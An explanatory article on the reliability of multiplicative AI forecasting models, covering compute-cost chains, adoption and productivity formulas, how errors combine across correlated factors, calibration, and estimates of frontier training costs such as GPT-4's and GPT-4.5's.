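# How reliable are compute-cost and adoption forecasts in models of AI timelines and economic impact?

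## What do AI timeline and impact models multiply together?

An AI timeline model calculates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, and an AI impact model calculates how much AI will add to economic output. Many of the best-known models of both types are *multiplicative models*, in which the modeller splits a large question into a few factors, estimates each one separately, and multiplies the estimates or computes a date from their product. Forecasters work this way because nobody has data on the large question, but they can look up the price of a chip or the share of firms that pay for AI software, or at least argue about it with figures.

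Timeline models often try to forecast *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, though exact definitions vary. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report from the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford to train a single "transformative model". *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to the report from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, explains that the transformation would come from running many copies of that model.

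### From dollars to a date

An AI system learns through *training*, in which a computer repeatedly runs data through a model and adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside it. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), just as distance is measured in kilometres and speed in kilometres per hour. Even specialists sometimes confuse the two. A footnote in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the whole economy, defines FLOP as operations per second, although the paper also gives the size of a training run in FLOP.

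The timeline chain starts with money. Take a developer with $1 billion worth of chips, at a price where each dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP a year (10¹⁸ is a 1 followed by eighteen zeros). The run lasts three months, and the developer's methods are four times as efficient as those of some earlier base year. Then:

**$1 billion × 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar × 0.25 years × 4 = 10²⁷ effective FLOP**

These are round numbers for illustration, but the second is close to *GATE*'s figure for a single Nvidia H100, an AI training chip, at $30,000.

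A developer's *willingness to spend* is how much it will pay for its largest training run, and the *price-performance* of computing is how many FLOP a dollar buys. Whether the modeller should also multiply by the length of the run depends on whether the developer buys or rents its computing. Buying chips gets the developer a certain speed, so the modeller has to multiply by time to get the number of operations. (The chips are still there when the run ends, so their price is more than the cost of the run.) A developer that rents computing by the hour pays for the operations directly. Its spending already reflects the length of the run, and multiplying by the length again would count it twice. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the hardware version, in which spending on chips and data centres, the price of computing and the length of the run give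 "real compute", and algorithmic progress turns that into effective compute.

From here on, *training cost* means the money spent on computation for a model's final training run. It excludes research, staff and failed runs unless otherwise stated.

*Algorithmic progress* is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Researchers find better ways to arrange a network or feed it data, so a result that once took a thousand operations takes five hundred. *Effective compute* is training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since the base year. In the example, the chips perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ actual operations. Methods from the base year would have needed four times as many to reach the same result, so the effective compute is 10²⁷ operations.

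The other side of the comparison is the *compute requirement*, the effective compute that a model assumes is necessary for a given level of AI. Both sides have to use the same base year, so Cotra stated her requirement in terms of what 2020 algorithms would need and counted later improvements on the supply side. She calculated the requirement by multiplying the operations that a model performs per second of experience, the length of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped or hurt, and the number of such stretches that training needs.

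Suppose the requirement is 10³⁰ effective FLOP. The developer above is short by a factor of 1,000. To turn the shortfall into a date, the modeller needs growth rates, which multiply in the same way as the levels do. If willingness to spend doubles every year, price-performance improves by a factor of 1.25, algorithmic efficiency by 1.6, and runs stay the same length, effective compute grows by 2 × 1.25 × 1.6 = 4 times a year. Five years of that give a factor of 1,024, and the developer gets there in five years. In general, with a requirement *R*, present effective compute *C* and yearly growth factor *g*:

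**years to wait = log(*R* / *C*) ÷ log(*g*)**

Timeline models are usually more complicated than this. They include an eventual slowdown in growth, since no company can double its spending forever, and a spread of possible values for the requirement. On a logarithmic scale, the core calculation is still the remaining gap divided by the growth rate.

### From tasks to productivity

The impact chain has fewer zeros. With invented figures again:

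**40% of tasks exposed × 25% adoption × 20% saving per use = 2% gain in productivity**

*Exposure* is the share of tasks that AI could technically perform or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The *adoption rate* is the share of people, firms or tasks that use AI, under a stated definition of use. The *saving per use* is how much less a task costs when AI does it or helps with it. If a 2% gain arrives over ten years, it adds about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

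Hulten's theorem, a result in economics, justifies multiplying these under some conditions. Roughly, if an activity makes up a tenth of the economy and becomes 20% cheaper, the economy gains a tenth of 20%, or 2%. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of the theorem to multiply the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them. That fraction has to weight tasks by how much firms spend on them, so a plain count of job duties gives the wrong share.

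*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, an OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, explicitly multiplies "micro-level gains", which come from studies of workers who use AI, by exposure and by adoption. It counts only firms that use AI in core business functions as adopters, because its formula assumes that an adopting firm uses AI for every task exposed to it. A looser survey would also count a firm where someone occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot, and the formula would then include savings on every exposed task at that firm. An adoption rate can therefore be accurate as a survey result but wrong for this calculation.

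*Labour productivity* is output per hour of work. *Total factor productivity* is output per combined unit of labour and capital (the machines, buildings and software that people work with). Filippucci and colleagues treat the savings as gains in total factor productivity, reasoning that a worker who finishes a task sooner also frees the desk and the computer sooner. The two measures can give different growth figures for the same technology, so comparing a forecast of one with a forecast of the other is misleading.

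### Where the chains join

Training is a fixed cost, because the developer pays for it once and can then copy the model any number of times. Running the model, or *inference*, takes computation every time somebody uses it. To stay in business, the developer has to recover both costs from its customers. Computing costs therefore affect the price of AI, which affects whether using it saves money. Suppose a task costs a firm $50 in wages and AI cuts that by $10, but the AI costs $4 to use. The firm saves $6, or 12% rather than 20%, and some firms that would buy at 20% will not buy at 12%.

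Use of AI brings in revenue, and that revenue, or investors' expectation of it, pays for the next training run. The willingness to spend that starts the timeline chain therefore depends on adoption. A modeller who forecasts spending and adoption separately may produce forecasts that cannot both be true, such as developers spending ever more on training while hardly anyone buys the product. Cotra's and Acemoglu's calculations each follow only one chain. *GATE* connects the two by having AI raise output and part of that output go back into AI.

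Developers can also shift cost between training and use. A more expensive training run can produce a model that is cheaper to use, while a model that was cheaper to train can sometimes do a harder task if its owner pays for more computation each time it is used. Developers therefore choose training cost and cost per use partly together, so a forecast of one contains an assumption about the other.

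### What it means for a forecast to be reliable

Nobody knows the factors exactly, so a careful forecaster gives a range of values and says how likely they are. Four terms come up often. An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so 10³⁰ is three orders of magnitude larger than 10²⁷, and half an order of magnitude is a factor of about 3.2. The *median* is the value that the forecaster thinks the truth is equally likely to be above or below. The *mean* is the average of the possible values, weighted by probability. A *90% interval* is a range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

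The median and mean can differ greatly when the possible values span many orders of magnitude. If a compute requirement is equally likely to be 10²⁸, 10³⁰ or 10³² FLOP, the median is 10³⁰ FLOP, but the mean is about 3.4 × 10³¹ FLOP, thirty-four times as large, because the highest value makes up nearly all of the sum. A reader who sees "the central estimate" therefore has to find out whether it is the median or the mean.

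A reliable forecast gives ranges that contain the truth as often as the forecaster claims and are narrow enough to guide a decision. Statisticians call these properties *calibration* and *sharpness*, and the standard account of them comes from weather forecasting. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, defines a method as calibrated if events to which it gives probability *p* happen with frequency *p*. A method is sharp if its intervals are shorter than those of a naive forecast, such as one that repeats the historical record.

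A forecast can be well calibrated without being sharp. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) compares two hypothetical weather forecasters, one who knows the current state of the atmosphere and one who issues the same long-run distribution every day. Both are right as often as they claim to be, but the second forecaster's intervals are about 1.4 times as wide and never change with the weather. The paper's rule is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration, which means being as precise as possible without claiming more than the record supports. An AI forecast that puts the arrival of transformative AI between 2028 and 2100 with 90% confidence may be well calibrated and still be of little help to a government that has to decide this year whether to approve a power station for data centres.

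To check calibration, analysts record where each outcome fell in its forecast distribution. If the forecasts are calibrated, the outcomes spread evenly, with about a tenth in the lowest tenth of the distributions, another tenth in the next, and so on. An even spread does not prove that the forecasts are good. Gneiting and colleagues discuss an example from the meteorologist Hamill in which a chief forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One guesses too high, one guesses too low, and one makes the range too wide. Their combined record looks almost perfectly calibrated, although every forecast is faulty.

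A more basic difficulty with AI timelines is that calibration can only be measured across many forecasts, and transformative AI will arrive at most once. One outcome cannot show whether a forecaster's 90% intervals contain the true value nine times in ten. The inputs are easier to judge because chip prices, training costs and adoption rates produce new observations every year, and much of the usable evidence about reliability concerns them. Reliable input forecasts make the final answer reliable only if the formula that combines them is sound.

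### Wrong numbers and wrong formulas

*Input uncertainty* is doubt about a factor's value. For example, price-performance may double in two years or in three, and more data would narrow the range. *Model uncertainty* is doubt about whether the model uses the right factors and combines them correctly. If it doesn't, a modeller could know every input exactly and still compute the wrong year. Epoch AI makes the same distinction in its documentation for *GATE*, describing the model's outputs as conditional forecasts that depend on both the model's specification and its parameter values.

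On the timeline side, the formula depends on when enough computation becomes affordable. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Cotra calls that moment a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI. Somebody still has to decide to spend the money and make the training work, and there may be a route to transformative AI that does not require one giant model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and a critic of Cotra's report, objected to the method more than to its numbers. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts that he expected a paradigm change that nobody could fit into a steady rate of algorithmic progress, so a better estimate of that rate would not answer his objection.

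Effective compute has no term for the supply or quality of training data, and it represents algorithmic progress as a single number, although an improvement may help more in a large training run than in a small one. *GATE* lists both among its own limitations, along with its assumption that the set of tasks is fixed and automation creates no new ones. That last assumption also matters for the impact chain, because exposure is a share of the tasks people do today. Impact models can also combine their inputs in different ways. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) starts from the same inputs of savings, exposure and adoption but uses a model of many industries that buy from one another, whereas simple multiplication would treat the economy as a single total.

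A 90% interval that a modeller computes from ranges for the inputs covers only uncertainty about those inputs. It is a 90% interval only if the formula is right, and few headlines mention this condition. Some modellers reserve some probability for errors they have not modelled. Cotra gave 10% of the weight to the possibility that all of her hypotheses put the compute requirement much too low. This helps, but it covers only one factor in one direction. It does not account for the possibility that the requirement is much lower than she thought, or that a requirement in training FLOP is the wrong thing to estimate.

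Doubt about a formula can become doubt about the value of one of its inputs. The four-factor product at the start of the timeline chain leaves out inference compute, which is a fault in the formula if inference compute lets a smaller model do a larger model's work. *GATE* adds a multiplier for it. The doubt is then about the size of the multiplier, which a modeller can measure and give a range, though the estimate may still be wrong.

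## How do errors combine when uncertain factors are multiplied?

Effective compute is the product of four factors, which are the developer's spending, price-performance, the length of the run and algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a modeller knows each factor only to within a factor of two, so its true value could be half the best guess or double it. The product could then be uncertain by a factor of 4 either way if the errors are independent, or by a factor of 16 if they all point in the same direction.

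### Adding errors on a logarithmic scale

Spreads are easier to work out for sums than for products, so statisticians take logarithms first:

**log(A × B × C × D) = log A + log B + log C + log D**

Doubling a number always adds 0.30 to its base-10 logarithm and halving it subtracts 0.30, so "a factor of two either way" is a fixed distance up or down on a log scale. Here the phrase means a 90% interval that runs from half the median to double it.

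The usual measure of spread is the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the *standard deviation*. If the factors are independent, so that an error in one carries no information about the errors in the others, the variances of their logs add. Four equal variances make four times the variance, which is only twice the standard deviation. If each log also follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, the 90% interval widens in the same proportion, from 0.30 to 0.60, and 0.60 on a log scale is a factor of 4. (A quantity whose log is normal is called *lognormal*.)

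The range grows this slowly because independent errors partly cancel. The chance that all four factors lie above the tops of their 90% intervals is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000. Some modellers multiply all the low ends together for a "low case" and all the high ends for a "high case". If the factors are independent, the resulting range extends a factor of 16 either way and would contain the truth 99.9% of the time, which makes it much too wide for a 90% interval.

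Without independence the sum has extra terms. For two factors:

**Var(log A + log B) = Var(log A) + Var(log B) + 2 Cov(log A, log B)**

*Covariance* measures whether two quantities move together. It is the average product of their deviations from their means, so it is positive if both tend to be too high or too low at the same time. *Correlation* is covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Four factors form six pairs, each of which contributes a covariance term. If every correlation is 1, no errors cancel, and the four distances of 0.30 add up to 1.20, a factor of 16.

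For the developer with 10²⁷ effective FLOP, the rule gives these ranges. The last column shows how often the narrow interval, a factor of 4 either way, would contain the true value.

| Correlation between each pair | Uncertainty of the product, either way | 90% interval, effective FLOP | Success rate of the factor-of-4 interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | factor of 4 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁷ | 90% |
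| 0.5 | factor of 9 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 9 × 10²⁷ | 70% |
| 1 | factor of 16 | 6 × 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 59% |

When *n* estimates are multiplied, each uncertain by a factor of *f* in either direction, their product is uncertain by a factor of *f* to the power √*n* if the errors are independent, and *f* to the power *n* if they are perfectly correlated. For nine estimates, each uncertain by a factor of two, the product is uncertain by a factor of 8 if the errors are independent and 512 if they are perfectly correlated.

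Dividing by an uncertain quantity adds its variance just as multiplying does, but the covariance term changes sign. Price-performance, for example, is a chip's performance divided by its price. If a forecaster overestimates both the speed and the price of the next chip, the two errors partly offset each other.

Whether independence is a fair assumption depends on what drives the factors. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) checked this for solar and wind power. The cost of a unit of electricity is roughly the cost of building the plant, times a yearly rate for repaying investors and running the plant, divided by the electricity it generates in a year. When they took logs and compared countries, the covariance terms made up less than 10% of the variance for solar and less than 5% for wind. They had expected this because construction cost depends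 mainly on technology, the repayment rate on finance and politics, and output on the weather. The same arithmetic applies to forecasting errors, although the study measured differences between countries.

Errors in the inputs to AI forecasts can share a cause. An investment boom raises spending on training runs and pays for more researchers, who find better algorithms, so a forecaster who underestimates the boom will probably underestimate both spending and algorithmic progress. The same person also often chooses all the inputs, and a cautious person may set each one a little too low. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra's largest error came with several smaller ones, all in the same direction. One forecast cannot establish that input errors are correlated, but it is a reason not to assume that the correlation is zero.

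Two forecasting methods can also share their errors. Moore's law, in its general form, predicts that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, while Wright's law predicts that it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two on past data and found that their errors had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. Agreement between their forecasts therefore adds little confidence.

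### Best guesses, means and medians

Correlation changes the centre of a forecast as well as its width. For any two uncertain quantities *X* and *Y*, with E standing for the mean:

**E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)**

Multiplying the means of two uncertain factors gives the mean of their product only when their covariance is zero. Suppose that AI adoption will be either 10% or 50%, and the saving per use either 10% or 30%, with even odds in each case. The means are 30% and 20%, and their product is 6%. If firms adopt AI widely only when the saving is large, those means stay the same, but the possible products are 10% × 10% = 1% and 50% × 30% = 15%, with a mean of 8%. If wide adoption instead brings in firms that gain little, the possible products are 10% × 30% = 3% and 50% × 10% = 5%, with a mean of 4%.

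A second difficulty remains even if the factors are independent, because a factor's mean and median can differ. For a lognormal quantity, with its long tail of high values, the gap has an exact size:

**mean = median × exp(σ² / 2)**

Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural log. A normal distribution's 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, and the natural log of 10 is 2.30. If the 90% interval spans a factor of 10 either way, σ is therefore about 2.30 ÷ 1.645 = 1.40. The mean is then about 2.7 times the median, and the true value has roughly a 76% chance of being below the mean.

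For a factor that is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, the mean is only 9% above the median. The product of four such factors has a mean 43% above its median if they are independent, and about four times its median if they are perfectly correlated. In both cases, the product of the four medians is the median of the product, provided that the logs are jointly normal. A modeller who multiplies two means by two medians, perhaps because the sources reported different statistics, gets neither the mean nor the median of the product.

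Which summary of the distribution to use depends on the decision. A funder who will pay for many training runs needs the mean cost, because the budget must also cover the rare expensive run. Someone who wants to know whether a developer will have enough computation by 2030 needs the share of the distribution above the requirement, which neither the mean nor the median gives.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) showed how badly a single number can mislead on such threshold questions. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why nobody had seen any sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. The Drake equation, the usual way to estimate how many there are, multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the number of years a detectable civilisation lasts. People who multiply their best guesses often get a large number, which makes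 the lack of any sign look like a paradox.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" begins with a simplified example in which nine factors multiply to give the probability that intelligent life arises at a star. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the best guess for each, 0.1, gives a probability of one in a billion, or an average of 100 inhabited systems in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. If that probability were certain, the chance of an empty galaxy would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The three researchers then ran a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which draws a random value for each factor, multiplies the values and repeats the process many times. The galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

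Because the factors in this example are independent, multiplying their means gives the correct mean, and the expected number of inhabited systems is still 100. The median is only about 9, since the mean is raised by a few draws with very high products. More than a fifth of the draws produce an empty galaxy. Multiplying best guesses gave the right mean but underestimated the probability of an empty galaxy by more than 42 orders of magnitude.

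For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues replaced each factor with a range reflecting current science. The mean was 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, but the median was 0.32, with a 52% chance that the number is below one. Most of that chance comes from one factor, the rate at which life begins on a habitable planet, which they gave a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. When they set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance was still 41%.

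That width is a judgement, and a reader who thinks biology constrains the origin of life more tightly will get a smaller chance. To rely less on their own judgement, the researchers also drew at random from published estimates of each factor and multiplied the draws. This gave a mean of 53 million, a median of 100 and a 30% chance of a number below one. Both methods treat the factors as uncorrelated, though the researchers tested two possible sources of correlation and found modest effects. Prantzos (2020), in *A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox*, argues for concentrating on the lifetime of civilisations rather than the origin of life, because lifetime limits how far each civilisation can spread. None of this justifies multiplying single numbers and reading the result as a probability.

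Timeline models have had a milder version of the problem. Cotra gave the compute requirement a wide distribution but used single values for some of the growth rates. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who criticised the model as overconfident because it used single values for the halving time of compute prices and algorithmic efficiency. Fixing a growth rate is particularly damaging because any error in the rate causes a forecast error that grows with time.

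### Errors in a level and errors in a growth rate

A timeline model divides the remaining gap by the growth rate, and errors in the two have different effects on the date. Take a gap of 9 orders of magnitude and two growth rates for effective compute, 2.4 times a year and 10.7 times a year. (The faster one is the rate that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives on the basis of Epoch AI's data.) Growth of 2.4 times a year adds 0.38 orders of magnitude annually, and growth of 10.7 times adds 1.03:

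**9 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 24 years, and 9 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 9 years**

If the growth rate is right but the requirement is wrong by a factor of ten, the gap is really 8 or 10 orders of magnitude, and the date moves by 1 ÷ 0.38 = 2.6 years at the slow rate and by about 1 year at the fast rate. A modeller would have to lower the requirement by a factor of about 470,000 to bring the slow forecast forward from 24 years to 9 without changing the growth rate.

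A given error in the requirement shifts the date by the same number of years whatever the size of the gap, while an error in the growth rate shifts it in proportion to the gap. With 3 orders of magnitude to go, the two growth rates give dates 5 years apart, and with 9 to go, the dates are 15 years apart. The growth rate therefore deserves the most attention in the longest-range forecasts.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* goes further, concluding that the choice between Cotra's rival hypotheses about the requirement hardly mattered over a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. That is fair for hypotheses that differ by a factor of ten or a hundred, but *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra's full distribution for the requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Crossing 20 orders takes 53 years at the slow rate and 19 at the fast one. An error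 of that size in the requirement matters as much as any plausible error in the growth rate, so the requirement seems unimportant only if one already trusts the middle of the distribution.

When two sources disagree about a growth rate, the forecast wait depends on how a modeller averages them. For rates of 2.4 and 10.7 times a year, the plain average is 6.55, which gives a wait of 11 years. Averaging on a log scale gives growth of about 5.1 times a year and a wait of about 13 years, while averaging the two waiting times gives about 16 years. The wait is inversely proportional to the log of the growth rate, so lowering the log rate lengthens the wait by more than raising it by the same amount shortens it. The average of the waiting times is therefore always at least as long as the wait at the average log rate.

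The 13-year estimate is right if growth will be slow in half the years and fast in the other half. If instead one of the two rates will hold throughout, and each is equally likely, the mean wait is 16 years, although AI would not arrive in year 16 at either rate. A planner would do better to keep both possible dates, because in this second case there is an even chance that the requirement is met within 9 years, and a plan built around year 13 or year 16 would then be too late.

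### How error grows with the forecast horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used long price records for many older technologies to estimate how fast forecast errors grow. They assumed that the log of a technology's cost changes each year by a steady trend plus a random shock, and that shocks accumulate. For example, if a shortage makes chips more expensive than expected this year, next year's price starts from that higher level.

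To forecast, they took the average yearly change over the last *m* years and extended it for τ more years. The error has two sources. The future shocks are unpredictable, and τ of them contribute a variance of τ times *K*², where *K* is the standard deviation of a single year's shock. The trend is also only an estimate from *m* noisy changes, with a variance of *K*² / *m*. That error repeats every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large. Adding the two gives:

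**expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ² / m)**

At short horizons the shocks dominate. Once the horizon is longer than the record, the error in the growth rate is the larger part. With shocks of about 10% a year (*K* = 0.1), the 90% interval for the cost would extend this far either way:

| Years ahead | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | factor of 1.7 | factor of 1.5 |
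| 10 | factor of 2.5 | factor of 1.9 |
| 20 | factor of 5.2 | factor of 3.0 |

(The table treats *K* as known. A forecaster who has to estimate it from the same short record needs wider intervals still.)

Farmer and Lafond then ran a *back-test*, which checks a method against past outcomes withheld from it. They used data on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. For each possible past year, they fitted the trend to the previous five yearly changes and compared the forecast with what happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts. Fitting the trend to more yearly changes reduced the errors roughly as expected, up to 16 changes, the most they tested in the main comparison.

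The simple formula predicted squared errors that were too low by about a factor of two, because the shocks were not independent. One year of unusually fast progress tended to precede another, and this covariance between successive years widened the spread. After the researchers added a single number for this persistence, the same for every technology, the predicted distribution of errors fitted well. They chose that number to match the observed errors, so the predicted size of the errors is partly a fit. But one number could not have produced agreement at all 20 horizons if the shape of the formula had been badly wrong.

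The choice of technologies makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known that nuclear power belonged on that list. The back-test therefore measures how well trends extrapolate for technologies that kept improving, while a real forecast also faces the risk that a technology stops improving. Even in this sample, progress was slightly slower than forecast at the longest horizons.

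Technologies that improve quickly also tend to improve less steadily. The price of memory chips fell by about 36% a year, with far larger yearly shocks than the price of milk, which fell by about 2% a year. Computing has improved faster than most things people buy, so the same pattern implies wide intervals for forecasts of its future cost.

The τ² term is the main problem for long AI forecasts. Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress covered only 2012 to 2019, as *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts, and her model extended decades ahead. Nobody has tested on comparable data whether algorithmic efficiency follows the same kind of random walk. If it does, about four-fifths of the expected squared error in a 30-year forecast based on seven years of data would come from error in the estimated rate. More years of data would improve such a forecast more than a better measurement of current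 efficiency.

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar panels, using 33 yearly changes. They expected prices to keep falling by about 10% a year and gave about a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They forecast the median cost rather than the mean, partly because the mean depends on the variance and, when the growth rate is uncertain, grows without limit at long horizons. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that renewable costs have since typically been within the method's 95% intervals. Farmer co-wrote both papers, so this is not an independent check, but the forecasts were on record before the outcomes.

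### Shares that cannot exceed 100%

The analysis so far suits quantities that can rise or fall by any factor, such as the price of computing. Adoption is a share, so it cannot exceed 100%. If the best guess for adoption is 60%, a factor of two either way gives an interval from 30% to 120%. A lognormal distribution with that interval puts about 11% of its probability on adoption above 100%.

Modellers usually keep adoption shares between 0 and 100% by working with odds, the share that has adopted divided by the share that has not. A 60% adoption rate, for example, corresponds to odds of 1.5. Odds can take any positive value, so a modeller can multiply or divide them by any positive factor, or give their log a normal distribution, and then convert the result back to a share.

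| Best guess for adoption | Factor of two either way on the share | Factor of two either way on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% to 10% | 2.6% to 9.5% |
| 60% | 30% to 120% | 43% to 75% |
| 90% | 45% to 180% | 82% to 95% |

The two methods nearly agree at 5% adoption, so a model built when few people used a technology can treat adoption like a cost without much error. But the same model fails as adoption rises.

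The 100% ceiling on adoption also makes the errors lopsided. If the best guess is 60%, the truth can be higher by a factor of 1.67 at most, but it could be lower by a factor of ten. An error in adoption can therefore lower a forecast of economic impact much more than it can raise it. For a lognormal cost the mean is above the median, but for an adoption rate near the ceiling, which has its long tail on the low side, the mean is usually below. A modeller who has both kinds of factor therefore cannot get an interval just by adding the variances of their logs. It is safer to run a simulation that draws the odds of adoption, converts them to a share and multiplies that by draws for the other factors, with any correlation between them built in.

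Adoption that starts at 20% and grows by half every year passes 100% in the fourth year. If the odds of adoption (the ratio of adopters to non-adopters) grow by half every year instead, adoption reaches 56% by then and slows as it approaches 100%, following the S-shaped curve common in studies of how technologies spread. Farmer and Lafond noticed a related difference in exploratory work, where production seemed more likely than cost to depart systematically from steady exponential growth.

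Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates, solar and wind power would reach the ceiling of supplying all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so deployment has to slow before then. The slowdown may also affect costs. Under Moore's law, they forecast a median solar cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. Under Wright's law, where cost depends on how much the industry has produced, slower deployment slows learning, and the median rises to $12–15. They consider the difference small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

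## How well has the cost of training compute been forecast?

Forecasts of training cost are harder to check than forecasts of solar panel cost, because training runs have no market price and developers rarely publish what they paid. Outsiders estimate the cost from the number of chips, how long the chips ran and what they cost at the time. Scoring a forecast therefore means comparing it with one of these estimates, and two sound estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of twenty because they count different things.

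### Three ways to price a training run

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of training 41 frontier models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. They define a frontier model as one that was among the ten with the most training compute when it was released.

Their preferred method charges a run for the value that the hardware loses while the run is using it. Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more for the same money, so the researchers let the value fall as fast as price-performance was improving, by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A chip is then worth about 72% of its purchase price after one year. For a short run, the calculation is roughly:

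**amortised cost ≈ value of the hardware at the start × length of the run in years × 0.32**

Suppose a developer bought a cluster of chips for $100 million a year ago and now uses all of it for a three-month training run. The run costs $72 million × 0.25 × 0.32, or about $5.8 million, where 0.32 is 0.14 times the natural log of 10. Electricity is extra and averages 9% of the total.

For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, this method puts the cost of the resources used up by the training run at $40 million. Acquiring the hardware, which had to be done before training could start, cost about $800 million. A modeller who confuses the two figures starts the forecast from a number that is wrong by a factor of about 20.

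The second method multiplies *chip-hours* (the number of chips times the hours they ran) by the cloud rental price. Its figures are about twice as high on average, because large developers usually own their chips or negotiate private terms. But the two methods give nearly the same growth rate, as they would if rental prices overstated every cost by the same factor. Since 2016, amortised cost has risen by a factor of 2.4 a year (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9) and rental cost by a factor of 2.5 (2.1 to 3.1).

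The estimated growth in training costs depended more on which models were included than on which method was used. Google has never sold its TPU chips, so Cottier and colleagues had to guess what they cost. When they excluded models trained on TPUs, their estimate rose to about a threefold increase per year.

Their third method covers a model's whole development, including staff, experiments and failed attempts. They applied it to only four models because it requires guessing how many people worked on each and for how much of their time. They assumed that all development takes 1.2 to 4 times the computation of the final run (a 90% interval), which raised the amortised hardware cost of GPT-4 to $90 million. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total cost across the four models. The method still leaves out the cost of acquiring training data and of the data centre's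 buildings.

### A billion dollars by 2027

Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They extrapolated from GPT-4's cost of $40 million at a growth rate of 2.4 times a year, which gives $40 million × 2.4^3.8, or $1.1 billion. The low and high ends of their interval for the growth rate give $560 million and $2.3 billion.

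That range is too narrow to be a 90% interval for the cost of the most expensive run. It accounts only for uncertainty in the average trend among the top ten models, and leaves out error in GPT-4's estimated cost and how far a single run can deviate from the average. The researchers thought a billion-dollar run might come sooner, and quoted Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, who said in 2024 that developers would spend close to that amount on a single run that year.

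Newer data show training costs growing faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of running estimates updated in November 2026, puts their growth at 3.5 times a year. It also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar 1.49 times a year since 2023. These figures are consistent, since multiplying growth in cost by growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the estimated growth in compute. If costs grew 3.5 times a year from GPT-4 onward, they would reach $1 billion in autumn 2025 and $4.7 billion by the start of 2027. The second figure is more than four times the earlier projection, less than four years after GPT-4. Part of the difference arises because Cottier and colleagues used a sample that started earlier and included many kinds of systems, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero.

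The outcome so far lies between the two trends. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A note in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts Grok 4's cost at around $500 million. For July 2025, the slower trend gives about $310 million and the faster one about $740 million. If the $500 million is a rental-price figure, the amortised cost would be closer to $250 million, slightly below the slower trend. Developers don't have to disclose larger runs, so the first billion-dollar run may already have taken place.

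### How much of the bill is the final run?

OpenAI rented its computing in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated what it paid to train GPT-4.5, its largest model of that period. Satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona helped the group to put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It put the length of the run at 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September, and the rental price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Taking the middle of each on a log scale:

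**63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million**

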